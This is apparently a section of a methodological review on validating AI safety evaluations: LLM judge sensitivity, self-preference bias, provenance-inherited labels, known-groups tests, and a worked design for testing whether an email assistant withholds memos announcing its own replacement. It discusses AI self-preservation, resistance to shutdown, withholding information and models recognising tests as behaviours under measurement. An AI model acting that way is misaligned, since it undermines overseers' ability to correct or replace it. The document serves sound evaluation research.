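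Someone has to decide which edits really change the correct verdict, and the test could become circular if a model did so. Chen and colleagues therefore used three separate model families and gave the decision to people:

1. A model from one family wrote the edit.
2. A model from another family checked that the facts and tone were the same and that only the requested feature had changed.
3. Three people independently read all 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence was the edited one, and said which of the two, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed.
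4. Models from the remaining families acted as judges.

Any two annotators agreed on about 85% of the pairs. The team kept a pair only if most annotators saw what the edit was meant to do, and dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below a preset limit of 75%. This left 246 of the 288 pairs in which the edit was meant to change the claim, and 96 of the 190 in which it was meant to leave the claim unchanged.

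An early version of the procedure shows why the human step mattered. That version also required the checking model to agree that an edit had enlarged the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits that reached this step, each time reporting the change but judging that it did not matter. In the final version, where the model's judgment no longer affected which edits were kept, it detected 24% of the scope edits and 9% of the strength edits. If the team had kept the requirement, the test would have contained mainly edits that models can detect, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they are.

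The judges gave graded scores, and the team chose the cutoff between verdicts so that each judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the neutral edits. On average, the seven judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the neutral edits (*S* = 0.945) and 32% of the edits that changed the claim (*R* = 0.319). They were responding to the construct, but they missed about two thirds of the changes that most of the human readers had noticed.

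| Edit | Kind | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
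| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Neutral | 8.4% |
| Make the tone more formal | Neutral | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Neutral | 2.9% |

On average, the judges were more sensitive to scope (0.383) than to strength (0.262). All seven showed this difference, though for one it was only 0.003. The two groups of edits also overlap, since the judges detected missing conditions more often than they detected a widened population.

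Sensitivity differed widely between judges. *R* was 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. None of the seven judges was its developer's strongest model, so stronger models may well be more sensitive. A judge's consistency was a poor indicator of its sensitivity. Haiku gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time, even with random variation turned off, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7 Flash did so 98% of the time but had an *R* of only 0.168.

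Chen and colleagues predict that letting several judges vote would raise *S* without raising *R*, but they have not tested this. In their abstract, they report that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but in the body of the paper they list this effect as unmeasured.

### Neutral edits that changed the claim

The generator had trouble writing neutral edits. When Chen and colleagues asked it to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed". Each phrase asserts something that the evidence didn't establish, even though it sounds like filler. For 67% of the 46 lengthened sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the claim had changed.

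Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem. The team then had a program reject any edit containing phrases from a fixed list, and the rate fell to 11% in a new batch of 46. Without the annotators, the team would have treated the padding as neutral, and a judge that correctly detected the new claims would have received a lower *S* because of a fault in the items.

Agreement among the annotators stayed low even after the filter. One annotator thought that explaining a term, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changes what a sentence claims, while the other two almost never thought so. The team dropped both types of edit that lengthened a sentence, so the figure of 0.945 covers only formatting, tone and word order, not length, which is one of the best-known influences on model judges. *S* could easily be lower if length were included.

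A tester who wanted neutral edits of a shutdown record would face the same difficulty. A generator asked to make "I will stop at midnight" more formal may produce "I intend to stop at midnight", which is a weaker commitment.

### Labels inherited from the generating prompt

A tester can also check a judge against records that already have labels. One easy way to get labels is to ask a generator for 100 records in which an assistant resists shutdown and 100 in which it complies, then use each request as the label. Chen and colleagues call such labels "provenance-inherited" because they come from the conditions that produced the record, not from anyone's reading of it. Even if all the labels are correct, they may make a poor test. If the generator writes longer records about resistance than about compliance, a judge that flags every long record will agree with the labels.

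Chen and colleagues tested how well surface features predict the labels in public datasets that researchers use to check judges. Each item is a pair of responses with a label marking one as better. They trained simple classifiers using only features such as length, punctuation, the number of hedging words and short strings of characters. On the four datasets that contain such pairs, the classifiers chose the response marked as better 55 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a dataset that some of the same researchers had built, where every label came from the generating conditions, the classifiers were right 99.6% of the time.

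Controlling one feature can create a new cue. RewardBench, one of the four datasets, limited the length of the better responses so that a judge couldn't succeed by favouring long ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. Such a cue was least useful on RM-Bench, which has each pair written in three styles. There it was right 54.7% of the time.

Surface features predicted the labels best on MT-Bench, at 67.4%, even though those labels are human votes. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, and can't tell whether their idea of inherited labels is incomplete or people tend to vote for longer answers.

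They recommend reporting a dataset's "validation power", which is how often people match the labels minus how often the best surface classifier does, with both corrected for chance. When the difference is near zero, a high agreement rate is not evidence that a judge understands the construct. The judge may still be reading the responses properly, but the dataset can't distinguish it from a judge that only counts words.

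### Forty transcripts scored by hand

After finishing the instructions for Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand, then had a range of models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team acknowledges that these two models probably benefited because it had refined the instructions by studying their mistakes. Opus agreed with people best on very low and very high scores, which is useful because Bloom's headline figure counts scores of 7 or more.

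This is good evidence that Opus can tell transcripts that clearly show a behaviour from those that clearly don't. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary run, because the team chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, and a wide range raises a correlation. Suppose the judge's scores equal the human scores plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation will be 0.89. In a run where most targets behave well and the human scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it will be 0.55.

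A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If a judge gave every transcript two points too many, the order would stay the same, but transcripts that deserved a 5 or 6 would count as cases of the behaviour. With 40 transcripts, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Each behaviour has only three or four transcripts, so the result doesn't establish how well Opus judges self-preservation.

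The correlation also does not measure *R*, because the 40 transcripts differ in many ways at once and a judge could rank them fairly well by how dramatic they are. To measure *R*, Gupta and colleagues would have needed pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the target resists.

The judges also scored the same 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, rarely changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably on self-preservation. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge responds to the construct, because a judge that gave every transcript a 4 would be perfectly consistent.

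Another result is hard to interpret because a single judge supplied all the scores. In tests of whether Sonnet 4.5 favours itself, transcripts the judge rated unrealistic or invalid also tended to score low on the behaviour, and removing them slightly raised the measured rate. Poor scenarios may fail to bring out the behaviour. But the judge may also have rated some scenarios invalid because the behaviour did not appear, in which case removing them discarded evidence of good conduct.

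### Why altered models are easy to recognise

Hand-scored transcripts test the judge but not the scenarios. To test both together, Gupta and colleagues ran a known-groups test with the Claude models they had instructed to behave oddly. The instructions covered ten behaviours, such as flattering users or treating objects as though they had moral worth. For each behaviour, they compared the instructed model with an ordinary one, using 50 conversations with each and repeating the comparison three times. Neither the judge nor the model playing the user had access to the instructions.

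Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, where the team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the finding of no difference seems to have been correct.

The nine successes show that the scenarios gave the altered models a chance to display the behaviour and that the judge detected it often enough. Low scores are harder to explain. For a behaviour called contextual optimism, 60% of the altered model's conversations in one set scored between 1 and 3. The model may not have followed its instructions, the scenarios may not have called for the behaviour, or the judge may have missed it.

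The test was also easy in that Gupta and colleagues used the same description of each behaviour to instruct the altered model and to generate the scenarios. The altered models therefore acted out the behaviour as the test defined it, but a model that acquired the behaviour in training might show it in a form that the description doesn't mention.

Even a poor judge can separate extreme cases. Suppose a judge flags 32% of the transcripts that contain a behaviour and 5% of those that don't. If an altered model shows the behaviour in 90% of its conversations and an ordinary model shows it in 5%, the judge will flag about 29% of the altered model's conversations and 6% of the ordinary model's. That difference would be clear after 50 conversations with each. But if two ordinary models show the behaviour in 20% and 10% of conversations, the judge will flag 10.4% and 7.7%, and a tester would need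 roughly 1,800 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the better-behaved model's flags would also be false alarms, a milder form of the problem with the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage flags.

A known-groups test is harder to pass when the groups are more alike. A tester could mix a few of the altered model's transcripts into a large set from the ordinary model and check whether the judge finds them. They could also run the flattery scenarios on a model altered to form emotional bonds with users. If that model scored as high as the flattering one, the test would be detecting warmth in general rather than flattery specifically.

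### Judging borderline conduct

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested judges on less obvious cases. It adapted Bloom to 12 countries and took most of its behaviours from Bloom's definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short dialogues around 11 questions that the definitions leave open, such as whether an AI that raises operational concerns before a shutdown is preserving itself or planning sensibly. Five people from each country each labelled the behaviour in 31 dialogues as present, partly present or absent, giving 1,860 labels.

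Four models labelled the same dialogues. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the human majority, scoring 0.633 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and chose the majority's exact answer 68% of the time. Bloom's 0.86 is a different statistic, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.633, but the harder cases probably account for some of the difference.

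People from the same country agreed with one another at only 0.280, which suggests that many of these dialogues have no settled answer. It doesn't mean that the models were better judges than people, because a majority vote cancels out some individual disagreement and is therefore a steadier standard to match. Sonnet had also written a justification for each possible answer, which could have steered people and models towards the same choices.

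Only one of the 11 questions had the same majority answer in all 12 countries. Ayad and colleagues attribute the variation to culture, but each country's annotators read dialogues adapted to that country, so differences between the texts could also explain it.

Such disagreement limits what any test of a judge can establish. If people can't agree whether raising concerns counts as self-preservation, nobody can say whether a judge should change its verdict when a tester adds such a concern to a record. The tester has to settle the definition before measuring *R* or leave those cases out, as Chen and colleagues did with the padding.

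### Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge's scores may also depend on whether a text resembles the judge's own writing. This would matter for Bloom's self-preservation benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.1 judged other Claude models. Such self-preference is different from the self-bias that arises when a model writes the test.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, looked for self-preference in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

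bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 3. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased merely for writing good answers.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was about the same, 1.26 places, when judges ranked a sample of answers without scoring criteria. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that comparison. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent the bias, and the judges are probably responding to style or shared ideas about what makes a good answer. In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was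 smaller, 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it scored other models' answers even more harshly. A tester who looked only at absolute scores, like those in Bloom, could wrongly conclude that it didn't favor its own answers. The biases also aren't fully comparable across judges. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible.

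#### The argument from real quality

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, argue that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so they could check which answers were correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges and chose their own answers more often.

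The researchers then looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, it was correct about 95 to 97% of the time in mathematics and 81 to 89% of the time in the other subjects.

This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either one, would be right 90% of the time if its own answer was correct in 90% of these cases. Cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right are more revealing. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they generally chose their own answer in such cases more often than weaker models did.

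#### The argument from flawed measurement

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question whether such figures show self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it guesses at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and a researcher counting those choices will report a self-preference rate of 50%.

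They propose a control. On a question that the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong, and compare

*P*(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − *P*(judge prefers the other model's wrong answer),

each time against the same reference answer. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal. On tasks without a correct answer, such as summarising, other models decided which responses were inferior.

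Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B had preferred its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 percentage points of that exceeded the control. Qwen2.5-72B had done so 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points of that exceeded the control, which was still highly significant. They conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier researchers often looked for it in the wrong models.

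The control also casts doubt on using lengthy reasoning to reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. With the control in place, reasoning reduced self-preference in some models, but Qwen models tended to show more of it when they reasoned.

#### What these arguments leave of the medical result

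Neither argument fully explains what Ansari and colleagues found. No doctors had checked the answers when the team reported its results, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the others did. But if there is one correct ranking, the eight judges can't all have been right, because the places of eight answers must average 4.5 and the judges placed their own at about 3.4 on average.

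Confusion could explain part of the result for the two Qwen models, because the panel put their answers near the bottom and a judge that ranks at random will move a poor answer towards the middle. Confusion can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places, because the other judges already put Sol's answers near the middle.

Shutdown scenarios have no answer key, so a tester can't separate justified from unjustified leniency as the mathematics studies did. The tester can still have judges from several developers score the same transcripts and check whether each judge is more lenient than the others towards its own developer's models. If Claude gives Claude transcripts an average of 3 while the other judges give them 5, and all the judges agree on the other models' transcripts, the choice of judge affects the comparison between developers. Someone would then have to read the disputed transcripts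 to see which judges were right.

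## What counts as adequate evidence

How much of this checking a developer has to do depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a developer gives two email assistants the same 200 memos, which announce that the assistants will be replaced. One assistant withholds 24% of the memos and the other 12%. A developer who only wants to know which assistant withholds more of these memos can mostly ignore what the memos measure. To claim that an assistant tends to resist replacement, the developer has to show that withholding a memo is a sign of resistance and that the assistant would also resist in other situations. To claim that the threat of replacement causes the withholding, the developer has to compare these memos with ones that are identical except for the threat.

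### Three claims and what each one needs

Kane's method of writing down every inference between a response and a conclusion works for all three claims.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: assistant X withholds more of these memos than assistant Y | The judge recognises withholding equally well in both assistants' records | People score a sample from each assistant, and the tester reports the judge's errors separately |
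| | The gap is too large to be chance | Repeated runs and a confidence interval |
| | Neither assistant gained from writing or grading the test | A generator and a judge from other model families |
| Tendency: assistant X tends to resist replacement | Withholding reflects resistance, not mistakes or ordinary caution | The rate for memos about neutral subjects, and measures of rival traits |
| | The judge's rate is close to the true rate | The judge's misses and false alarms on records that people have scored |
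| | The memos represent other situations in which X could resist | Independently written scenarios with other means of resisting |
| | X would act the same way in real work | Measures of test recognition, and comparisons with real sessions |
| Cause: the threat of replacement makes X withhold memos | The two versions differ only in the threat | Blind readers, ratings of rival constructs and placebo questions |
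| | X registers the threat | Questions to copies of X, or measurements of its internal activity |
| | Withholding depends on the threat, not on its wording | Reworded threats, and the same words about something harmless |
| | The judge treats both versions alike | Finished records with only the program's name changed |

The comparison needs the least evidence, but it can still go wrong. Suppose both assistants withhold 24% of the memos, but the judge misses half of Y's cases because Y politely explains why it is waiting. The judge's results will show 24% for X and 12% for Y. Its overall accuracy will still be 94%, so the tester has to check its errors on each assistant separately. The wording of the conclusion also matters, because saying that X "scored worse on self-preservation" is a claim about a tendency.

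Showing what causes a behaviour takes different evidence from showing that a model has a general tendency towards it. The difference in a behaviour's rate between two versions of a test item can be about right, and so help identify a cause, even when the rates themselves are wrong. A model might also resist replacement in offices, laboratories and banks for reasons nobody has identified. A developer could reasonably delay a release on that evidence alone, but would need to know the cause to train the behaviour away. Teaching the model to accept replacement won't help if it withholds memos out of concern for confidentiality.

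Strong evidence for one inference doesn't make up for a gap in another. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that losses at successive stages of a test compound. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when a model writes the tasks, 80% when a model simulates the user and 75% when a judge scores the result, only 42% is left. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is unclear what a percentage of "valid signal" would mean, but the general point seems right. Caban adds that the true figure is probably lower when one company's models do every job, because their errors are related.

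Caban also proposes that standards should rise with the stakes. Raters' agreement beyond chance should reach at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when the score decides whether a system goes into use. A rising standard makes sense, but agreement can't replace the other evidence in the table. Caban points out that if the simulated user is unrealistic, even judges who agree perfectly are scoring distorted conversations.

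### A validation file for the memo experiment

The memo experiment needs evidence of causation, which its designers could collect in a validation file, a dated record of what they intended, checked and found. The thresholds in this example are illustrative, and designers can choose others as long as they write them down before seeing any results.

The file begins with a definition. Both versions say that the office will permanently replace a program, which in version A is the one the target is running as and in version B is one the target doesn't depend on. The versions should not differ in urgency, hostility, secrecy or how much the news would upset the staff. Bean and colleagues advise designers to say what a disputed term excludes and to measure its parts separately. The file therefore defines withholding as failing to send the memo by the end of the working day. Sending it late or asking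 a manager to confirm it counts as something else.

The designers then choose a generator, a validator and a judge from three developers, none of which made the target. This makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out. They write a recipe, made up of a prompt for the generator and a script that inserts the name Alder or Birch, and use it to produce 200 practice pairs.

#### Blind readers

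Three people who had no part in writing the recipe read 20 of the practice pairs, along with the target's instructions. They see the two versions in random order and don't know what the designers changed. They describe in their own words how the versions differ and what an assistant might conclude from each. They then learn the intended difference, and judge whether the pair contains it and whether anything else they noticed could affect the target's behaviour. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether models can spot flaws in research designs, uses a similar order. Its readers compare an original and an altered design without labels, then see the intended flaw and decide whether it is real. The open question should come first because a rating scale can cover only the differences that designers have already thought of.

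The readers' answers can reveal a failed generator or an unclear definition. When Chen and colleagues had a model turn single observations into general rules, annotators agreed 85% of the time, but they often agreed that the edit had changed nothing, and only 26 of the 45 edits were usable. On edits that added an explanation, the annotators agreed only 40% of the time. If readers agree that version A contains no threat, the generator has failed and the designers should change the recipe. Disagreement about whether it contains one probably means the definition is unclear, and better memos won't help.

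#### Ratings of rival constructs

A different group of people reads single memos and rates each from 1 to 7 for threat to the assistant, urgency, hostility, secrecy and distress to the staff. The two versions should differ clearly in threat and hardly at all in the other four ratings. A small study could easily miss a difference in hostility, for example, so the designers should require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in each of those four ratings to lie within half a point of zero.

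That requirement determines how many ratings are needed. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with 60 ratings of each version the interval extends about 0.54 points either side of the estimate, and the memos would fail even if the measured difference were zero. With 200 ratings of each version, the interval extends about 0.29 points either side, and the memos can pass.

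#### The check on the target

The designers run the practice pairs on the target, copy each conversation just before the target acts, and question the copy. In at least 90% of the version A runs, the copy's answers should state that the office is replacing the program the copy is running as. Its answers to placebo questions, such as whether the sender meant the assistant to read the memo, should be about the same in both versions. Passing shows that the target can report the threat, but doesn't show that the threat caused the withholding.

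The designers also ask the copies whether the memo comes from a test. If the target suspects a test 5 percentage points more often in version A, and suspicion has the same effect in both versions, the difference in suspicion can explain at most 5 points of the gap in withholding.

#### The held-out set

When the practice pairs pass, the designers freeze the recipe and generate 200 new pairs, each from its own base memo. They store a dated copy. The readers inspect a random sample, and the designers can still remove faulty pairs under rules already in the file. The target receives the new memos only after this step. From then on, the designers keep every pair, however the target responds. If they change the recipe, they must generate a new set.

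After the run, three people score 100 of the target's records with the program's name hidden, so they can't tell version A from version B. The designers then compare the judge's errors in the two versions.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose the readers inspect a random sample of the new pairs and find no faults. If a share *p* of all the pairs the recipe could produce is faulty, the chance of finding none in *n* pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that remains possible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

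*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Pairs inspected, with no faults found | Highest fault rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the size of the result. Faults in 5% of the pairs can account for at most 5 points of the 12-point gap, but faults in 14% could account for all of it. Sixty pairs are therefore about the right number for the memo experiment, and 20 are too few. A tester who reports that a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios would need a larger sample, because even 300 clean scenarios would not rule out that faulty ones explain the entire rate.

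One fault among 60 pairs raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. These limits assume that the readers notice every fault. If they notice only 70% of faults, the fault rate could be as high as 7% even if they find none in 60 pairs. For a tester who cares only about these 200 pairs, and not about others from the same recipe, the limit is slightly lower, at eight faulty pairs, or 4%.

The sample has to be random, and the pairs have to be independent. If the generator had made five variants of each of 40 memos, the variants would probably share their faults, so inspecting 60 pairs would be no better than inspecting 40. Inspecting more pairs also does little to reveal a flaw that affects all of them, such as a slightly harsh tone in every version A.

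### Planted faults

If the designers want the validator to check the pairs that nobody reads, they can measure how well it does by planting faults in pairs that the readers have approved. The faults should include clerical errors, such as a missing attachment, and confounds, such as a request for secrecy that appears only in version A. If the validator catches 40 of 50, its detection rate for such faults is probably between 67% and 89%.

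The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many faulty pairs the validator misses. Suppose it flags some of the 140 unread pairs, and people confirm that eight of the flagged pairs are faulty. If the detection rate is 80%, there were probably about ten faulty pairs, so the validator missed about two. The estimate is four missed pairs at a detection rate of 67% and one at 89%.

A single detection rate can be misleading. A validator that catches all of 40 clerical faults and none of ten confounds scores 40 out of 50. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, shows how much the kind of fault can matter. It planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual faults, which misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. Four model judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual faults as errors. A confound in a memo seems more like a misstated rule than a wrong digit,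 so designers should report the detection rate for confounds separately.

*EngTrace* also has a good rule for counting detected faults. Each judge saw the same step with and without the fault, and the fault counted as caught only if the judge flagged the faulty version and not the other. A validator that flags everything would therefore score zero.

Planted faults can make a validator look better or worse than it is:

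- They may be too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The initial errors were so basic that models had no trouble with them. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text, including a sentence explaining how a paper had calculated its main measure. The memo designers could likewise delete the manager's approval from version A and leave it in version B.
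- They may carry a label. In an experiment on reviewing computer code, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), the planted claims had names such as "SEED-A", which a model could recognise as marking a fake. Its perfect record on those claims therefore proved little.
- They may not be faults. Readers with graduate-level training in machine learning checked the flaws in *Tampered ML*, which estimates that 86% were valid. If the same were true of the memos, seven of the 50 planted faults would be harmless, and a perfect validator would score only 43.
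- Repeated runs may make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each clinical model always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 independent results, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%.

### Results that should lead the designers to discard items

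If designers decide what counts as failure only after seeing the target's behaviour, they will be tempted to excuse the items that gave the result they expected. The file should therefore state the consequences of failure in advance.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Readers agree that a pair lacks the threat or has another difference that matters | Discard the pair. If this happens more than once in 60 pairs, discard the set and change the recipe |
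| Readers can't agree on whether the memos contain a threat | Discard the set and rewrite the definition |
| The interval for any rival construct extends beyond half a point | Discard the set as evidence about the cause |
| Fewer than 90% of the copies register the threat | Discard the set and rewrite the announcement |
| Suspicion of a test differs by more than 5 points between versions | Discard the set as evidence about the cause |
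| The validator catches fewer than 40 of 50 planted confounds | Ignore its approvals and have people read every pair |
| The judge makes clearly more errors in one version than in the other | Keep the pairs but have people score the records |
| The effect disappears when the threat is reworded | Keep the pairs but withdraw the claim about the cause |
| The target forwards every memo in both versions | Keep the pairs and report the result |

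A set of test items that can't establish the cause of a behavior may still support a more modest claim. If version A is more hostile than version B, the designers can't attribute the difference in results to the threat, but they can still report which of two assistants withheld more of the memos.

### Whether a model can replace the human readers

#### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

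1. Everyone labels the items, and so does the model.
2. The tester sets one person aside and measures how well that person's label and the model's label each match the labels of the others, item by item.
3. The tester calculates *ρ*(model), the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the absent person does, and *ρ*(person), the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
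4. The model wins against that person if *ρ*(model) is significantly greater than *ρ*(person) − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The tester repeats this for each person, with a correction for multiple tests. If the model wins against at least half of them, it passes.

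On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

The test is a poor way to choose a validator when faults are rare. Suppose three readers check 100 pairs, five of them faulty, and each reader finds exactly those five. A validator that approves everything finds none of the faults but matches the readers on the other 95 pairs, so *ρ*(model) is 0.95 and *ρ*(person) is 1. The difference is small enough for the validator to win against all three readers, even with an allowance of only 0.1.

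Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and a model that also gave mostly top scores passed the evaluation on that question. They suggest giving rare labels more weight. Adding planted faults to the sample would also help. Tang and Qu found that models could agree with people on most grammar items and still miss most of the bad ones. They recommend reporting how many human-rejected items a validator catches.

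*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. A model passes if the tester is confident that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. Because the measure corrects for chance, the validator that approves everything would clearly fail. In the example with five faulty pairs, that validator would lower agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

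About 100 items were often enough for this version. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions on one set of images because its correct labels were known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

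Passing either test shows that a model is an acceptable substitute for one more person from the same group, but not that the group is right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses errors that the model shares with people. Low agreement within the group also makes the test easier to pass. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement beyond chance fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. That minimum, which is for deciding whether to replace a reader, is far below the 0.80 that Caban would require of a score that decides whether a system goes into use.

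#### Validation without human labels

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) argues that human labels are themselves unreliable and proposes a way to validate a model's labels without them. A model labels a passage, for example as negative in sentiment. It then writes many new passages from the label, and a program measures how similar they are in meaning to the original. The label passes if they are about as similar as one would expect if the original had also been written from that label.

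A model that checks itself in this way could easily be consistent but wrong, so Hansen adds two requirements. First, when the model labels new passages it has written, it must give each one the label it was written from. Hansen's examples require this at least 90% of the time. Second, passages written from different labels must differ in meaning.

Hansen tried the method on sentences from financial news. For sentences on which all human annotators had agreed, the method validated 82% of the labels, and the model's labels matched the human ones 92% of the time. For sentences on which they had agreed less, the figures were 68% and 65%. In a separate example, the method correctly rejected a model's claim that a passage from a bank's annual report discussed investments, but it also rejected some labels that seemed right. A rejection is therefore a reason to recheck a label but doesn't prove that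 the label is wrong.

Hansen acknowledges that validation can miss one kind of circular error. If the model swaps positive and negative both when it reads and when it writes, the mistakes cancel out. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, which is reasonable for news articles, because a journalist wrote the original and the model has to reproduce its meaning. In the memo experiment, however, a model also wrote the original. If the generator and the validator both take "a threat to the assistant" to mean that an office assistant is being fired, the validator will write memos about fired workers, label them as threats and find them very similar to the generator's.

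The method is also unsuited to finding confounds, because it tests whether a label fits a passage. A hostile memo about Alder's replacement does contain a threat, so the label fits. The hostility would even help the memos pass, since it makes the two versions easier to tell apart. Models also refuse to write some material they can recognise, such as hate speech, which could rule out the method for some safety scenarios.

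#### What people have to decide

Chen and colleagues take the opposite position from Hansen and have people decide what an edit changes, to keep the test from becoming circular. This is convincing for questions about what a text means or what counts as misconduct, but people can't determine what the target understood.

Hansen's doubts about human labels are still worth taking seriously. People get tired and apply rules inconsistently, and they may not do the work themselves. Hansen cites an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. A tester who hires crowd workers may pay for human validation and receive labels from another model. For 60 pairs, it is better to use a few readers whom the designers know and can supervise.

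It seems sensible for people to judge a random sample and the planted faults, and for a model to check the remaining items once the designers know how often it errs. A model can also suggest where people should look. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that combines a language model with ordinary programs to find defects in benchmarks. The tool gives each finding a confidence score, but the scores aren't calibrated, and experts still have to decide which defects are real.

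### Cost, disagreement and technical items

The memo experiment takes a modest amount of human work, which is justified for evidence that might delay a release. If a reader needs five minutes for a pair, three readers need 5 hours between them for the 20 practice pairs and 15 hours for 60 of the final pairs. At two minutes each, the 400 ratings of single memos take about 13 hours. Three people who spend three minutes on each of 100 records need another 15 hours. The total is about 48 hours, a little more than one person's working week, not counting the time needed to plant the faults.

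The cost of validation is harder to justify for a tool that generates tests for dozens of behaviours in a few days. Designers can save money by validating a generation method once and reusing it, as long as they inspect a fresh sample whenever they change the generator or the prompt. They can also limit their claims. For example, a developer who uses a test only to compare two versions of a model mainly needs people to score records from both versions.

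When readers still disagree after the designers have clarified the definition, a majority vote may hide a real difference of opinion. The designers can report the result under each interpretation. If the gap is 12 points when asking a manager to confirm counts as withholding and 3 points when it doesn't, the report needs to give both figures. Disagreement may also depend on readers' demographic group. Omar and colleagues found that four models could replace a typical rater in judging whether chatbot conversations were safe. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx raters.

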